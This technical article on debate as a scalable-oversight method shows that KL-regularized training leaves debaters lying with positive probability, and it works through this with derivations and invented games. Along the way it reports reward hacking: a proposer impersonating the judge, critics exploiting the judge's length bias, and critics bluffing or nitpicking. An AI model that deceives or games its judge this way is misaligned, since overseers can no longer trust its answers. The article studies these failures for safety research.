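# The residual probability of lying in KL-regularized debate equilibria

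## Debate, honest equilibria and training with a reference policy

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions when human supervisors cannot check the answers. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue in front of a judge, and training rewards the one that the judge finds more convincing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor can give useful feedback to a stronger system. Proponents hope that lies will be easy for an opponent to attack, so that training produces debaters who answer honestly.

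### The debate game

In the original version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Nobody assigns sides, so neither debater has to defend something false. After training, users can skip the debate and take the answer.

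Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known none of this beforehand, and only needs to follow one line of objections to a point simple enough to assess, rather than survey everything relevant to the choice. They also prove that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to include problems far harder than such a judge could decide alone.

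With real judges, debate depends on the empirical claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". The early evidence came from a small game with images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that they chose to reveal. One debater argued for the true digit, and the other had to commit in advance to a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. In the debates, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, and the liar won about one game in nine.

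Many recent experiments give the debaters unequal roles, with a proposer giving an answer and a critic arguing against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both roles on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model as a fixed judge. They polled the judge eight times per debate, and if six votes went to the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

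### What an honest equilibrium is

In a zero-sum game, each player's gain is the other's loss. The rewards in the mathematics experiment add up to one instead of zero, but this does not affect how to play well, because subtracting a constant from a player's reward never changes that player's best choice.

A pure strategy is a fixed choice, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each choice. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any pure strategy, so it is safest to play each move a third of the time. A language model that samples its responses is also playing a mixed strategy. That strategy is its policy, the probabilities it gives to the possible responses to a question. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own.

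An invented example shows how honesty can be the equilibrium. Suppose two debaters each give either an honest or a dishonest answer. If only one is honest, the judge picks that debater with probability 0.8. Otherwise, each wins half the time. Against an honest opponent, an honest answer therefore has an expected reward of 0.5 and a dishonest one 0.2. Against a dishonest opponent, the expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.5. Honesty earns 0.3 more in both cases, and this difference is the margin. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both debaters to answer honestly with probability one. Lying even one time in a hundred would lower a debater's expected reward by 0.003.

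In this game the equilibrium probability of a dishonest answer is exactly zero for any positive margin, however small. The debaters are honest only because the judge favors honesty. If the judge picked the honest debater only 40% of the time, by the same reasoning they would lie in equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in *every* Nash equilibrium, since training might otherwise settle in a dishonest one.

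They also asked whether play close to an equilibrium is honest, since no practical system plays optimally. They hoped that debaters near the equilibrium would sometimes miss an argument but would not mislead the judge on purpose, though they admitted that their case for this was far from solid. They thought it would depend on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with seeing a flaw exposed. They treated whether training can find such play as a separate question. They worried that training might cycle, with both debaters becoming honest and losing the skill of refuting lies because they no longer need it, until one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

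These worries are about training that fails to reach the intended equilibrium. Language-model training also commonly penalizes KL divergence from a reference policy, which raises a different worry because the penalty changes the equilibrium itself.

### The reference policy and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from a model that already writes well. Many trainers keep a frozen copy of that model, called the reference policy and written ρ here, and penalize the new model for drifting away from it. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference policy is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

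Such a reference has full support, meaning that it gives every possible answer a probability above zero. At each step, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Exponentials are always positive, so no token gets a probability of zero. The probability of a whole response is a finite product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. For example, a response of four tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.1 turns up about once in a million samples. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that the starting model has full support and notes that all standard autoregressive models, which write token by token in this way, have it.

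In debate, the reference policy therefore gives some probability to every false answer a debater could write. Any one wording may be extremely unlikely, but the total probability of all dishonest answers to a question, called the reference false mass, can still be large.

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a trained policy π it is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ρ(y) ),

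where the sum runs over all answers y. In words, it is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of how much more likely π makes the answer than ρ does. Take a question with just two answers, and a reference that gives the honest one 0.8 and the dishonest one 0.2. A policy that has moved to 0.95 and 0.05 has a divergence of 0.95 × log(0.95/0.8) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.2), which is 0.163 − 0.069, or 0.094 with natural logarithms. Other policies compare as follows.

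| Dishonest answer under π | KL(π‖ρ) |
|---|---|
| 0.20 (same as the reference) | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.094 |
| 0.01 | 0.181 |
| 0 | 0.223 |

Even the perfectly honest policy has a finite divergence from the reference, so the penalty does not forbid it. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), a paper that applies statistical physics to language models, states that the divergence is finite only if the policy gives probability zero to every answer that the reference does. Using any such answer would make the divergence infinite, but a full-support reference gives every answer a positive probability. The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two policies, which is one reason it is not a true distance. Swapping ρ and the 0.95 policy changes the result from 0.094 to 0.140.

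The two-answer example largely carries over to real questions, which have far more possible answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with noisy rewards, splits the divergence exactly into a part for the shift in probability between good and bad answers and further parts for shifts within each group. The figures in the table are therefore exact for a debater that moves probability from lies to truths without changing the relative odds within each group. They are a lower bound for a debater that also learns to prefer some lies, or some truths, over others.

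The trained policy then maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π‖ρ),

the form set out in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of how training software handles this penalty. The weight β is called the temperature. To see what it does, return to the invented game and an honest opponent. A debater that stays at the 0.8 and 0.2 reference expects a reward of 0.44 and pays no penalty. Moving to 0.95 and 0.05 raises the expected reward to 0.485. With β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.009 and the move is well worth making. With β at 1 the penalty is 0.094, more than twice the gain, and the debater does better to stay where it was.

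In practice, software estimates the divergence by comparing the log-probabilities that the two policies assign to each token the model generates. Early work on language models adjusted β automatically to keep the divergence near a chosen value, according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the course that accompanies the textbook. The lecture gives a fixed β of 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, a public training codebase.

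### Why trainers use the penalty, and when they drop it

The standard reason for adding the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy trained only to maximize a learned reward may exploit errors in that reward. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* also cites the risk that the model loses skills it already had.

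A debate judge can be exploited in the same way. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, it learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The starting model presumably wrote them rarely, in which case a KL penalty would have discouraged them. Adding a critic removed most of this behavior, but in early trials critics could write at length and soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers, which was remedied with a word limit.

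Some recent training recipes omit the penalty. The developers of the GLM-5 model removed it from their reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026). Lambert reports that recent recipes for the Kimi models have no reference policy, and that his own team, training agents to work in a computer terminal, set β to zero after finding that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. These recipes rely heavily on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimization than learned ones. Most implementations of training on human preferences still had the penalty in 2026. Debate looks more like training on human preferences, since its reward is the opinion of a judge whom the debaters can fool.

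At least one debate experiment did include a KL penalty. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on a variant called prover–estimator debate, with a penalty that tied the prover to its starting model. The training failed to produce truthful reasoning. This is weak evidence about the penalty, because the model was small and only the prover played a penalized game, while its opponent learned by ordinary supervised training. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary training algorithm, so their results are not evidence for or against the penalty.

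### Dishonest answers and incorrect answers

An answer is dishonest if the debater itself represents it as false, and incorrect if it is false in fact. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is honest but wrong. A model lies if it knows the capital is Canberra but says it is Sydney. A model that believes the capital is Sydney but says Canberra in order to deceive is also dishonest, though an ordinary accuracy score would count its answer as a success.

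Debate experiments mostly measure correctness. Kenton and colleagues compare the proposer's final answer with a reference solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate without training the debaters, and checks whether the judge correctly labels answers to coding and logic problems as right or wrong. The research group Arcadia Alignment, which imitates training by picking the best of many sampled answers, also tracks the proposer's accuracy. The closest thing to a test of deliberate falsehood is a trial in which Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, though it sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. As training went on, it ignored the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test, and their measure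 was still accuracy.

An error rate from such an experiment therefore includes both lies and honest mistakes, so it does not measure the rate of lying. The mathematics of the KL penalty, however, applies to any class of answers, whether "dishonest" or "incorrect", that has a probability under the reference policy and an expected reward from the judge.

When both debaters have a KL penalty, a regularized equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each debater maximizes its reward minus its own penalty, given the other's policy. The two penalized rewards no longer sum to zero, but adding the other debater's penalty to each one makes the game zero-sum again without changing any best reply. Without the penalties, the probability of lying goes to zero if the judge favors the truth against every opponent. With them, each debater is also penalized for moving away from a reference policy that sometimes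 lies, which raises the question of whether the equilibrium is still honest.

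## Why a KL penalty never removes the dishonest answer

If a debater's opponent has a fixed policy, each answer y the debater could give has an expected reward u(y), averaged over the opponent's replies and the judge's verdicts. Anything true of the best policy against every fixed opponent is also true of both debaters in a regularized equilibrium. The mathematics below is standard in KL-regularized training, but its application to debate is a derivation from the model, not an experimental finding.

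### The best policy against a fixed opponent

The debater chooses its probabilities π(y) to maximize

Σ π(y) u(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ρ(y) ),

and the probabilities must add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof that uses a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for handling such a constraint. Add λ( Σ π(y) − 1 ) to the objective and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

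u(y) − β( log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, log π(y) must equal log ρ(y) + u(y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating gives

π(y) = ρ(y) exp( u(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp( u(y)/β ) over all answers. Training therefore multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Exponentials are never zero, and with full support neither is ρ(y), so every answer keeps a positive probability, including every lie.

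Dymetman uses an identity to prove that the policy above, π*, is optimal, which a zero derivative alone does not show. The penalized reward of any policy π is β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), and the divergence is positive unless π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by β times its divergence from π*.

### The odds of lying

Dividing the formula for a lie by the formula for a truth cancels Z:

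π(lie) / π(truth) = ( ρ(lie) / ρ(truth) ) × exp( −Δ/β ).

The odds of lying equal the reference policy's odds times a factor that depends only on the ratio of the margin to the temperature β. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β, so β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. With many possible answers, the formula holds for each pair of a lie and a truth. It also holds for the total probabilities of lies and truths if all lies have one expected reward and all truths have another.

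Suppose the reference policy lies with probability 0.2, so its odds of lying are 0.25, and the judge favors the truth by a margin of 0.5. At β = 0.5, these odds are multiplied by exp(−1), or 0.368, and fall to 0.092, which is a probability of 8.4%. The table gives the probability of lying for other temperatures, and for judges who are neutral or who favor the lie.

| β | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 0 | Δ = −0.5 |
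|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2% | 20% | 29.2% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 20% | 40.5% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 20% | 64.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.17% | 20% | 97.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.0011% | 20% | 99.98% |

If the margin is positive, the debater lies less often than the reference, and lowering the temperature makes lying rarer. If the margin is zero, the reward favors neither answer, so the debater lies exactly as often as the reference at every temperature. If the margin is negative, the debater lies more often than the reference, and lowering the temperature makes lying more common. The word "residual" fits only the positive case, where the reward reduces lying and the penalty keeps it from disappearing. When the margin is negative, the reward increases lying and the penalty limits the increase.

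In the previous section's invented game, the margin was 0.3 for every opponent policy. With a reference false mass of 0.2 and β at 0.1, each debater therefore lies 1.2% of the time in the regularized equilibrium and never lies in the ordinary one. In most games the margin depends on how the opponent plays, so the odds formula must use the margin at the opponent's equilibrium policy.

### Why a little lying always pays

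Suppose a debater that never lies moves a small probability ε from the truth to the lie. Its expected reward falls by Δε. Its divergence from the reference also falls, because the reference sometimes lies, and for small ε this reduces the penalty by about βε log(1/ε). Per unit of probability moved, the loss in reward is always Δ, but the reduction in the penalty is about β log(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. So however small β is and however strongly the judge favors the truth, the debater does better by lying with some small probability than by never lying.

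With β = 0.1, Δ = 0.5 and a reference false mass of 0.2, lying 1% of the time lowers the expected reward by 0.005 and the penalty by only 0.0042, so never lying would be better. Lying 0.1% of the time lowers the reward by 0.0005 and the penalty by 0.00065, which makes it a net improvement over never lying. The optimum is 0.17%, where a slight increase in lying would lower the reward and the penalty equally.

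The argument relies on the logarithm, whose slope becomes infinite at zero. Some other penalties have a finite slope there and can reach zero.

### A lower bound, and the temperature for a given target

A simple bound covers any mixture of lies and truths with different rewards. Let R be the range of rewards, the highest possible minus the lowest. No answer earns less than the minimum, and Z cannot exceed exp( maximum/β ), so

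π(lie) ≥ ρ(lie) exp( −R/β ).

The bound does not depend on the opponent or the judge. If rewards range from zero to one and the reference policy gives false answers a total probability of 0.2, a debater at temperature β = 0.5 lies at least 2.7% of the time, even if the judge is never wrong. At β = 0.1, the bound falls to about one in 110,000. A better judge can bring the debater's rate of lying closer to the bound, but only a lower temperature, a wider range of rewards or a more honest reference policy can lower the bound itself.

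Trainers can also work backwards from a target. Solving the odds formula for β gives

β = Δ / ( log( (1 − p)/p ) + log( ρ(lie)/ρ(truth) ) ),

where p is the target probability of lying. With a margin of 0.5 and a reference false mass of 0.2, a target of 1% needs a β of 0.156, a target of 0.1% needs 0.091, and one in a million needs 0.040. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold reduction in lying adds only about 2.3 to the required ratio Δ/β. Only a β of zero would give a target of zero.

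Dymetman derives the same relation for a verifier that gives correct answers a reward of one and others zero, which makes the margin one. Getting 90% correct answers requires a β of 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. As β goes to zero, the optimum approaches the reference conditioned on being correct, which keeps the relative odds of the correct answers and removes the incorrect ones, but at any positive β the incorrect answers keep some probability.

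These figures describe the optimal policy, which a real training run can miss. A neural network can represent only some policies, and Dymetman argues that at low temperatures this limit pushes training toward a few highly rewarded answers. The incentive to reach the exact optimum is also weak. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identity above to tasks with many steps, and shows that finding a policy within ε of the best penalized reward is equivalent to finding one within ε/β of π* in KL divergence. In the example with β = 0.1, a debater that never lied would get a penalized reward only 0.00017 below the optimum, and one that lied 0.5% of the time, about three times the optimal rate, would fall 0.00021 below it. Noise in the judge's verdicts could easily hide such differences, so a finite run might end with a lying rate above or below the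 optimal 0.17%. At β = 0.5, where the optimal rate is 8.4%, never lying would lower the penalized reward by 0.044, so the incentive to reach the optimum is much stronger.

### The same formula in economics

Economists arrived at a similar formula for describing people who make mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined an equilibrium in which players choose strategies according to their relative expected payoffs, with some error, and assume that others do too. In the most common version, the logit equilibrium, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(expected payoff/β), where β measures the noise. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that every action then has a positive probability and that mistakes are rarer when they reduce a player's expected payoff more.

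Part of the motivation came from laboratory experiments on games such as the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game and take the larger share of the money, or to pass and let the total grow. Standard theory predicts that the first player ends it at once, but according to Goeree and colleagues fewer than 10% of players do. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the error goes to zero. In debate, this corresponds to lowering β until the debaters play the unpenalized game.

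The logit formula implicitly uses a uniform reference policy, which gives every action the same probability, so no reference appears in the formula. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) defines the logit player's problem as maximizing expected payoff plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With n actions, the KL divergence from a uniform reference is log n minus the entropy, so the entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward that reference lead to the same policy. A logit player facing a truth and a lie with equal payoffs would choose each half the time. With a margin of 0.5 in favor of the truth and β = 0.5, it would lie 26.9% of the time, while the debater whose reference policy lies 20% of the time would lie 8.4% of the time.

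A debater that optimizes its KL-penalized reward perfectly still lies sometimes, because the optimal policy includes some lying. Making the debater more capable therefore would not eliminate the lying. The economic model often treats the randomness as error. However, *Homogeneity Bias*, a paper on populations of KL-penalized players, notes a 2002 result by Mattsson and Weibull that the logit formula also describes players who make no mistakes but must spend effort to carry out a strategy. The KL penalty plays the same role as that effort.

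### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and the factor exp( u(y)/β ) as the evidence. In the running example, the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the truth. At β = 0.1 the reward adds evidence of about 148 to 1, so the posterior odds are about 594 to 1. The dishonest answer keeps a positive probability because finite evidence cannot reduce a positive prior to zero.

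Korbak and colleagues consider this an advantage. Without the penalty, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring text, so it loses the variety and often the fluency it started with. They would not want this even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. An entropy bonus can also help a two-player game train well. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator writes flawed reasoning steps and a reward model learns to catch them. The reward model was then used to guide GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on benchmark problems. Removing the entropy bonus from the game lowered overall accuracy on these problems from 85.2% to 80.9%, which the researchers attribute to less stable training. In debate, however, the KL penalty that preserves variety also keeps the probability of lying above zero.

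Korbak and colleagues also describe a different target distribution, which gives forbidden outputs zero probability and keeps the relative odds of the others. This suits a ban on swear words, because a program can recognize them. Banning lies this way would require a rule that identifies them, and debate is meant for questions where supervisors have no such rule.

### Training with a noisy grader

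The formulas above describe the optimum, and *Rate or Fate?* studies how training approaches it. The paper uses one model and an automatic grader instead of two debaters and a judge, and it tracks incorrect answers, whether or not they are dishonest. The grader, which sometimes errs, gives a reward of one or zero. Correct answers receive a one at the true positive rate, TPR, and wrong answers at the false positive rate, FPR. These rates are therefore the expected rewards of correct and wrong answers, and their difference, Youden's index J = TPR − FPR, is the margin Δ in this setting.

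The model trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Let p be the total probability of wrong answers, σ(p) the standard deviation of the reward and η the learning rate. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the paper derives

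dp/dt = −η ( J / σ(p) ) [ p(1 − p) ]².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers decline toward zero. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. With several kinds of answers, training with a positive J concentrates probability on the correct answer that was most common at the start. It also spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong answers, which makes that probability slower to remove.

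An experiment tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. Unit tests checked each program, and some of the outcomes were then flipped at random. Each condition had five runs of 1,410 training steps, with eight sampled answers per problem. The original model solved about 12.8% of 594 problems outside the training set on its first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
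|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results fit the predicted change at J = 0. Even a slightly misleading grader almost destroyed the model's ability, although the researchers note that the software may have contributed by giving zero reward to overlong answers. The experiment cannot show whether wrong answers eventually disappear, because even with a perfect grader the model failed on about 79% of the new problems. The grader's errors were also random, whereas a debate judge is likely to err on the most persuasive falsehoods. As debaters learn to exploit those errors, J could fall during training. The theory allows J to change, but the experiment kept it fixed.

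### What the penalty adds to the noisy-grader model

With a KL penalty, the model in *Rate or Fate?* gains a second force that pulls p back toward the reference's probability of wrong answers. The two forces balance where

β ( log( p/(1 − p) ) − log( ρ(wrong)/ρ(correct) ) ) = −η ( J / σ(p) ) p(1 − p) C,

where C is a positive number that depends on how the policy divides its probability within the correct and wrong groups. For fixed C there is exactly one balance point, because the left side rises from minus infinity to plus infinity as p goes from zero to one, while the right side stays bounded. The paper proves that training approaches this point from any start strictly between zero and one. The balance point lies between zero and the reference's value if J is positive, equals the reference's value if J is zero, and lies above it if J is negative. These are the same cases as in the odds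 formula. The researchers set β to zero in all their experiments, so the balance point remains a theoretical result.

Its exact position differs from the one given by the odds formula, in which the right side would be −J. One reason is that GRPO's rescaling replaces the margin J by J/σ(p). Since the standard deviation of a reward of one or zero is at most one half, rescaling at least doubles the margin. The other reason is the factor p(1 − p) C, which appears because the paper uses ordinary gradient steps for the reward but natural gradient steps, which adjust for the geometry of probabilities, for the penalty. If the paper used the same kind of step for both, this factor and the learning rate would cancel, leaving the odds formula with J/σ(p) as the margin.

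All three versions leave a positive probability of a wrong answer, but its size depends heavily on how the training software combines the reward with the penalty. Suppose the grader errs a quarter of the time in each direction, so that J is 0.5, the reference is wrong 20% of the time, and β is 0.1. The odds formula gives 0.17% wrong answers with unscaled rewards and about two in a million with the rescaled margin. The paper's equation, with η × C set to one for illustration, gives about 9%, and reducing β to 0.01 lowers this only to about 2%. In that equation, the push against wrong answers weakens as they become rare, so their probability falls roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially.

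Rescaling could in principle invalidate the lower bound, which assumes a limited range of rewards. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, σ(p) goes to zero along with p, and the rescaled margin grows without limit. Real training uses small groups, which keep the range limited. With eight answers per group, every rescaled reward lies between −3 and 3.

### Without the penalty, wrong answers fade slowly

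Setting β to zero removes the floor, but *Rate or Fate?* predicts that wrong answers then disappear slowly. A rare wrong answer is seldom sampled, so training has few chances to make it less likely. If the grader sometimes rejects correct answers, the probability of a wrong one eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. Going from 1% to 0.1% then takes about nine times as many steps as it took to reach 1%. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, the probability eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², which is faster but still much slower than exponential decay.

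The experiment gives little support for these rates. At J = 0.3, the grader that never rejected a correct answer should have led to faster progress in the long run, but it produced the worse model, 14.6% against 16.0%. The paper presents this result as support for its prediction, although it predicted the opposite order. The equation can explain this as an early effect. When about 87% of answers are wrong, the grader with no false positives gives few rewards, so their standard deviation is small and rescaling amplifies the signal. At that stage, the equation predicts that this grader will lead to progress more than twice as fast as the other. The runs were probably too short to show the eventual rates.

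Stopping early also keeps a model near its reference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes stopping at a chosen divergence as implicit KL regularization, though it says the exact Bayesian result probably doesn't carry over. A debater trained without a penalty for a finite time would therefore probably still lie occasionally. More training would make those lies rarer if the margin stayed positive, whereas with a fixed penalty it would only bring the debater closer to an optimum that includes them.

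## How the two debaters together set the judge's margin

The odds formula takes the margin as given, but in a debate the margin depends partly on the opponent. A lie that a good objection would expose may go undetected after a poor one. The opponent is also learning, so the margin and the two policies must be solved for together. The games in this section are illustrative, with invented payoffs and lying rates that are calculated from equations, not measured.

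### Two coupled equations

Let U(y, z) be the first debater's expected reward when it plays y and the second debater plays z. The second debater receives 1 − U. Applying the single-debater result of the previous section to each side gives

π₁(y) = ρ₁(y) exp( U(y, π₂)/β ) / Z₁

π₂(z) = ρ₂(z) exp( −U(π₁, z)/β ) / Z₂,

where U(y, π₂) is the average of U(y, z) over the second debater's policy and U(π₁, z) is the average over the first's. Each policy appears on the right-hand side of the other's equation, and a regularized equilibrium is a pair that satisfies both. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, also give each player its own reference policy.

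Such a pair always exists if β is above zero. The two penalized rewards combine into one objective,

U(π₁, π₂) − β KL(π₁‖ρ₁) + β KL(π₂‖ρ₂),

which the first debater maximizes and the second minimizes. The expected reward is linear in each debater's own probabilities and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so each side's penalized objective is strictly concave. Each debater therefore has exactly one best reply to any opponent, and that reply changes smoothly as the opponent changes. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one pair of policies that are best replies to each other.

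There is also only one such pair. Suppose (A, B) and (A′, B′) were both equilibria. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so (A, B′) would be an equilibrium too, and B and B′ would both be best replies to A. When β > 0, a policy has only one best reply, so B and B′ must be the same policy. The same argument applies to A and A′. It fails at β = 0, because a debater can then have many equally good replies. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) relies on this uniqueness for games in which both players share a reference policy, as two copies of one language model would. Chen and colleagues extend the approach to games with several steps by solving the last step first and working backwards.

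Penalizing divergence from a fixed policy moves the equilibrium away from that of the original game. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) bound how far the players can move from their reference policies. The two divergences add up to at most ε/β, where ε is the total the players could gain if each switched to its best unpenalized reply to the other's reference policy. If the reference policies are already hard to exploit, the players therefore stay close to them.

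### A game in which the opponent does not matter

Suppose both debaters answer at once. An honest answer beats a lie with probability 0.5 + m, and two answers of the same type each win half the time. If the opponent lies with probability q, an honest answer earns 0.5 + mq and a lie earns 0.5 − m + mq. The difference is m for every q, because an opponent who lies more often raises both rewards by the same amount.

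The two equations can then be solved separately, and the odds formula applies to each debater directly with Δ = m. The invented game in the first section is an example, with m = 0.3. At β = 0.1, a debater in that game lies 1.2% of the time, even if the opponent's reference lies more often. An opponent whose reference lies 40% of the time would lie 3.2% of the time. If both references lie 20% of the time, the winning answer is false in about 0.5% of debates, since the judge usually rejects the lie when only one debater lies. A user who skips the debate and takes one debater's answer gets a false answer 1.2% of the time.

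### A game in which the critic matters

With a proposer and a critic, the calculation changes. The proposer gives an honest answer or a lie. The critic either checks the answer for real flaws or bluffs, meaning that it raises an objection without having found anything. The critic has to choose before it knows whether the answer is false. The judge accepts the answer with these probabilities:

| | Critic checks | Critic bluffs |
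|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lie | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The proposer's reward is the probability that the judge accepts its answer, and the critic's is the probability that the judge rejects it. If the critic checks an honest answer, it finds nothing and reassures the judge, but if it bluffs, the judge rejects the answer 30% of the time. The judge rejects a lie 80% of the time when the critic checks and 40% of the time when it bluffs.

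If the critic checks with probability c, honesty beats lying by 0.7c + 0.1(1 − c), so the margin is

Δ = 0.1 + 0.6c.

If the proposer lies with probability q, the critic gains 0.4q − 0.2(1 − q) = 0.6q − 0.2 more from checking than from bluffing. Checking is therefore better only if more than a third of the answers are lies. Without a KL penalty, the proposer is always honest in equilibrium because the margin is positive for every c, so the critic always bluffs.

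Now let the proposer's reference lie 30% of the time and the critic's reference check half the time. The coupled equations become

log( q/(1 − q) ) = log( 0.3/0.7 ) − (0.1 + 0.6c)/β

log( c/(1 − c) ) = (0.6q − 0.2)/β.

One can find the equilibrium by letting the players reply to each other in turn. At β = 0.1, the critic's best reply to the reference proposer is to check 45% of the time. Against that critic, the proposer would lie only 1.0% of the time. Checking is then a poor use of the critic's turn, so the critic cuts it to 13%, and lying rises back to 6.9%. In further rounds the lying rate is 5.4%, 5.8% and then 5.7%, where it settles. The critic always checks more when the proposer lies more, and the proposer always lies less when the critic checks more, so their reply curves can cross only once.

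| β | Critic checks | Margin | Proposer lies | Proposer lies if the critic always checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.295 | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.196 | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 2.9% | 0.117 | 4.0% | 1 in 2.8 million |
| 0.02 | 0.005% | 0.100 | 0.3% | below 1 in 10¹⁵ |

When the proposer is mostly honest, the critic gains little by checking, and without checking the margin that keeps the proposer honest shrinks. At β = 0.1, this raises lying from 0.04% to 5.7%. It also makes lowering β, the usual remedy, less effective. Halving β to 0.05 would cut lying to 0.8% if the margin stayed at 0.196, but the critic also bluffs more at the lower temperature, so lying falls only to 4.0%. As β goes to zero, the margin approaches 0.1, its value against a critic who never checks. At low temperatures, the trainer therefore has to plan for the margin against a bluffing critic. Reducing lying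 to one in a million takes a β of about 0.008 in this game, compared with 0.054 if the critic always checked.

Trained critics do drift in this direction. Kenton and colleagues gave some of their critics an "Honest Broker" prompt, which told them to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, and told others to argue against the solution. Both kinds developed the same adversarial habits, including nitpicking ambiguous wording. The critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. But this experiment does not show the second half of the loop, in which a worse critic lets the proposer become less accurate, because the proposer's accuracy did not fall. The loop should matter most when errors are rare, and here the proposer's accuracy peaked at about 75% on validation problems, so the critic still had many wrong answers to find.

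### Whether training finds the equilibrium

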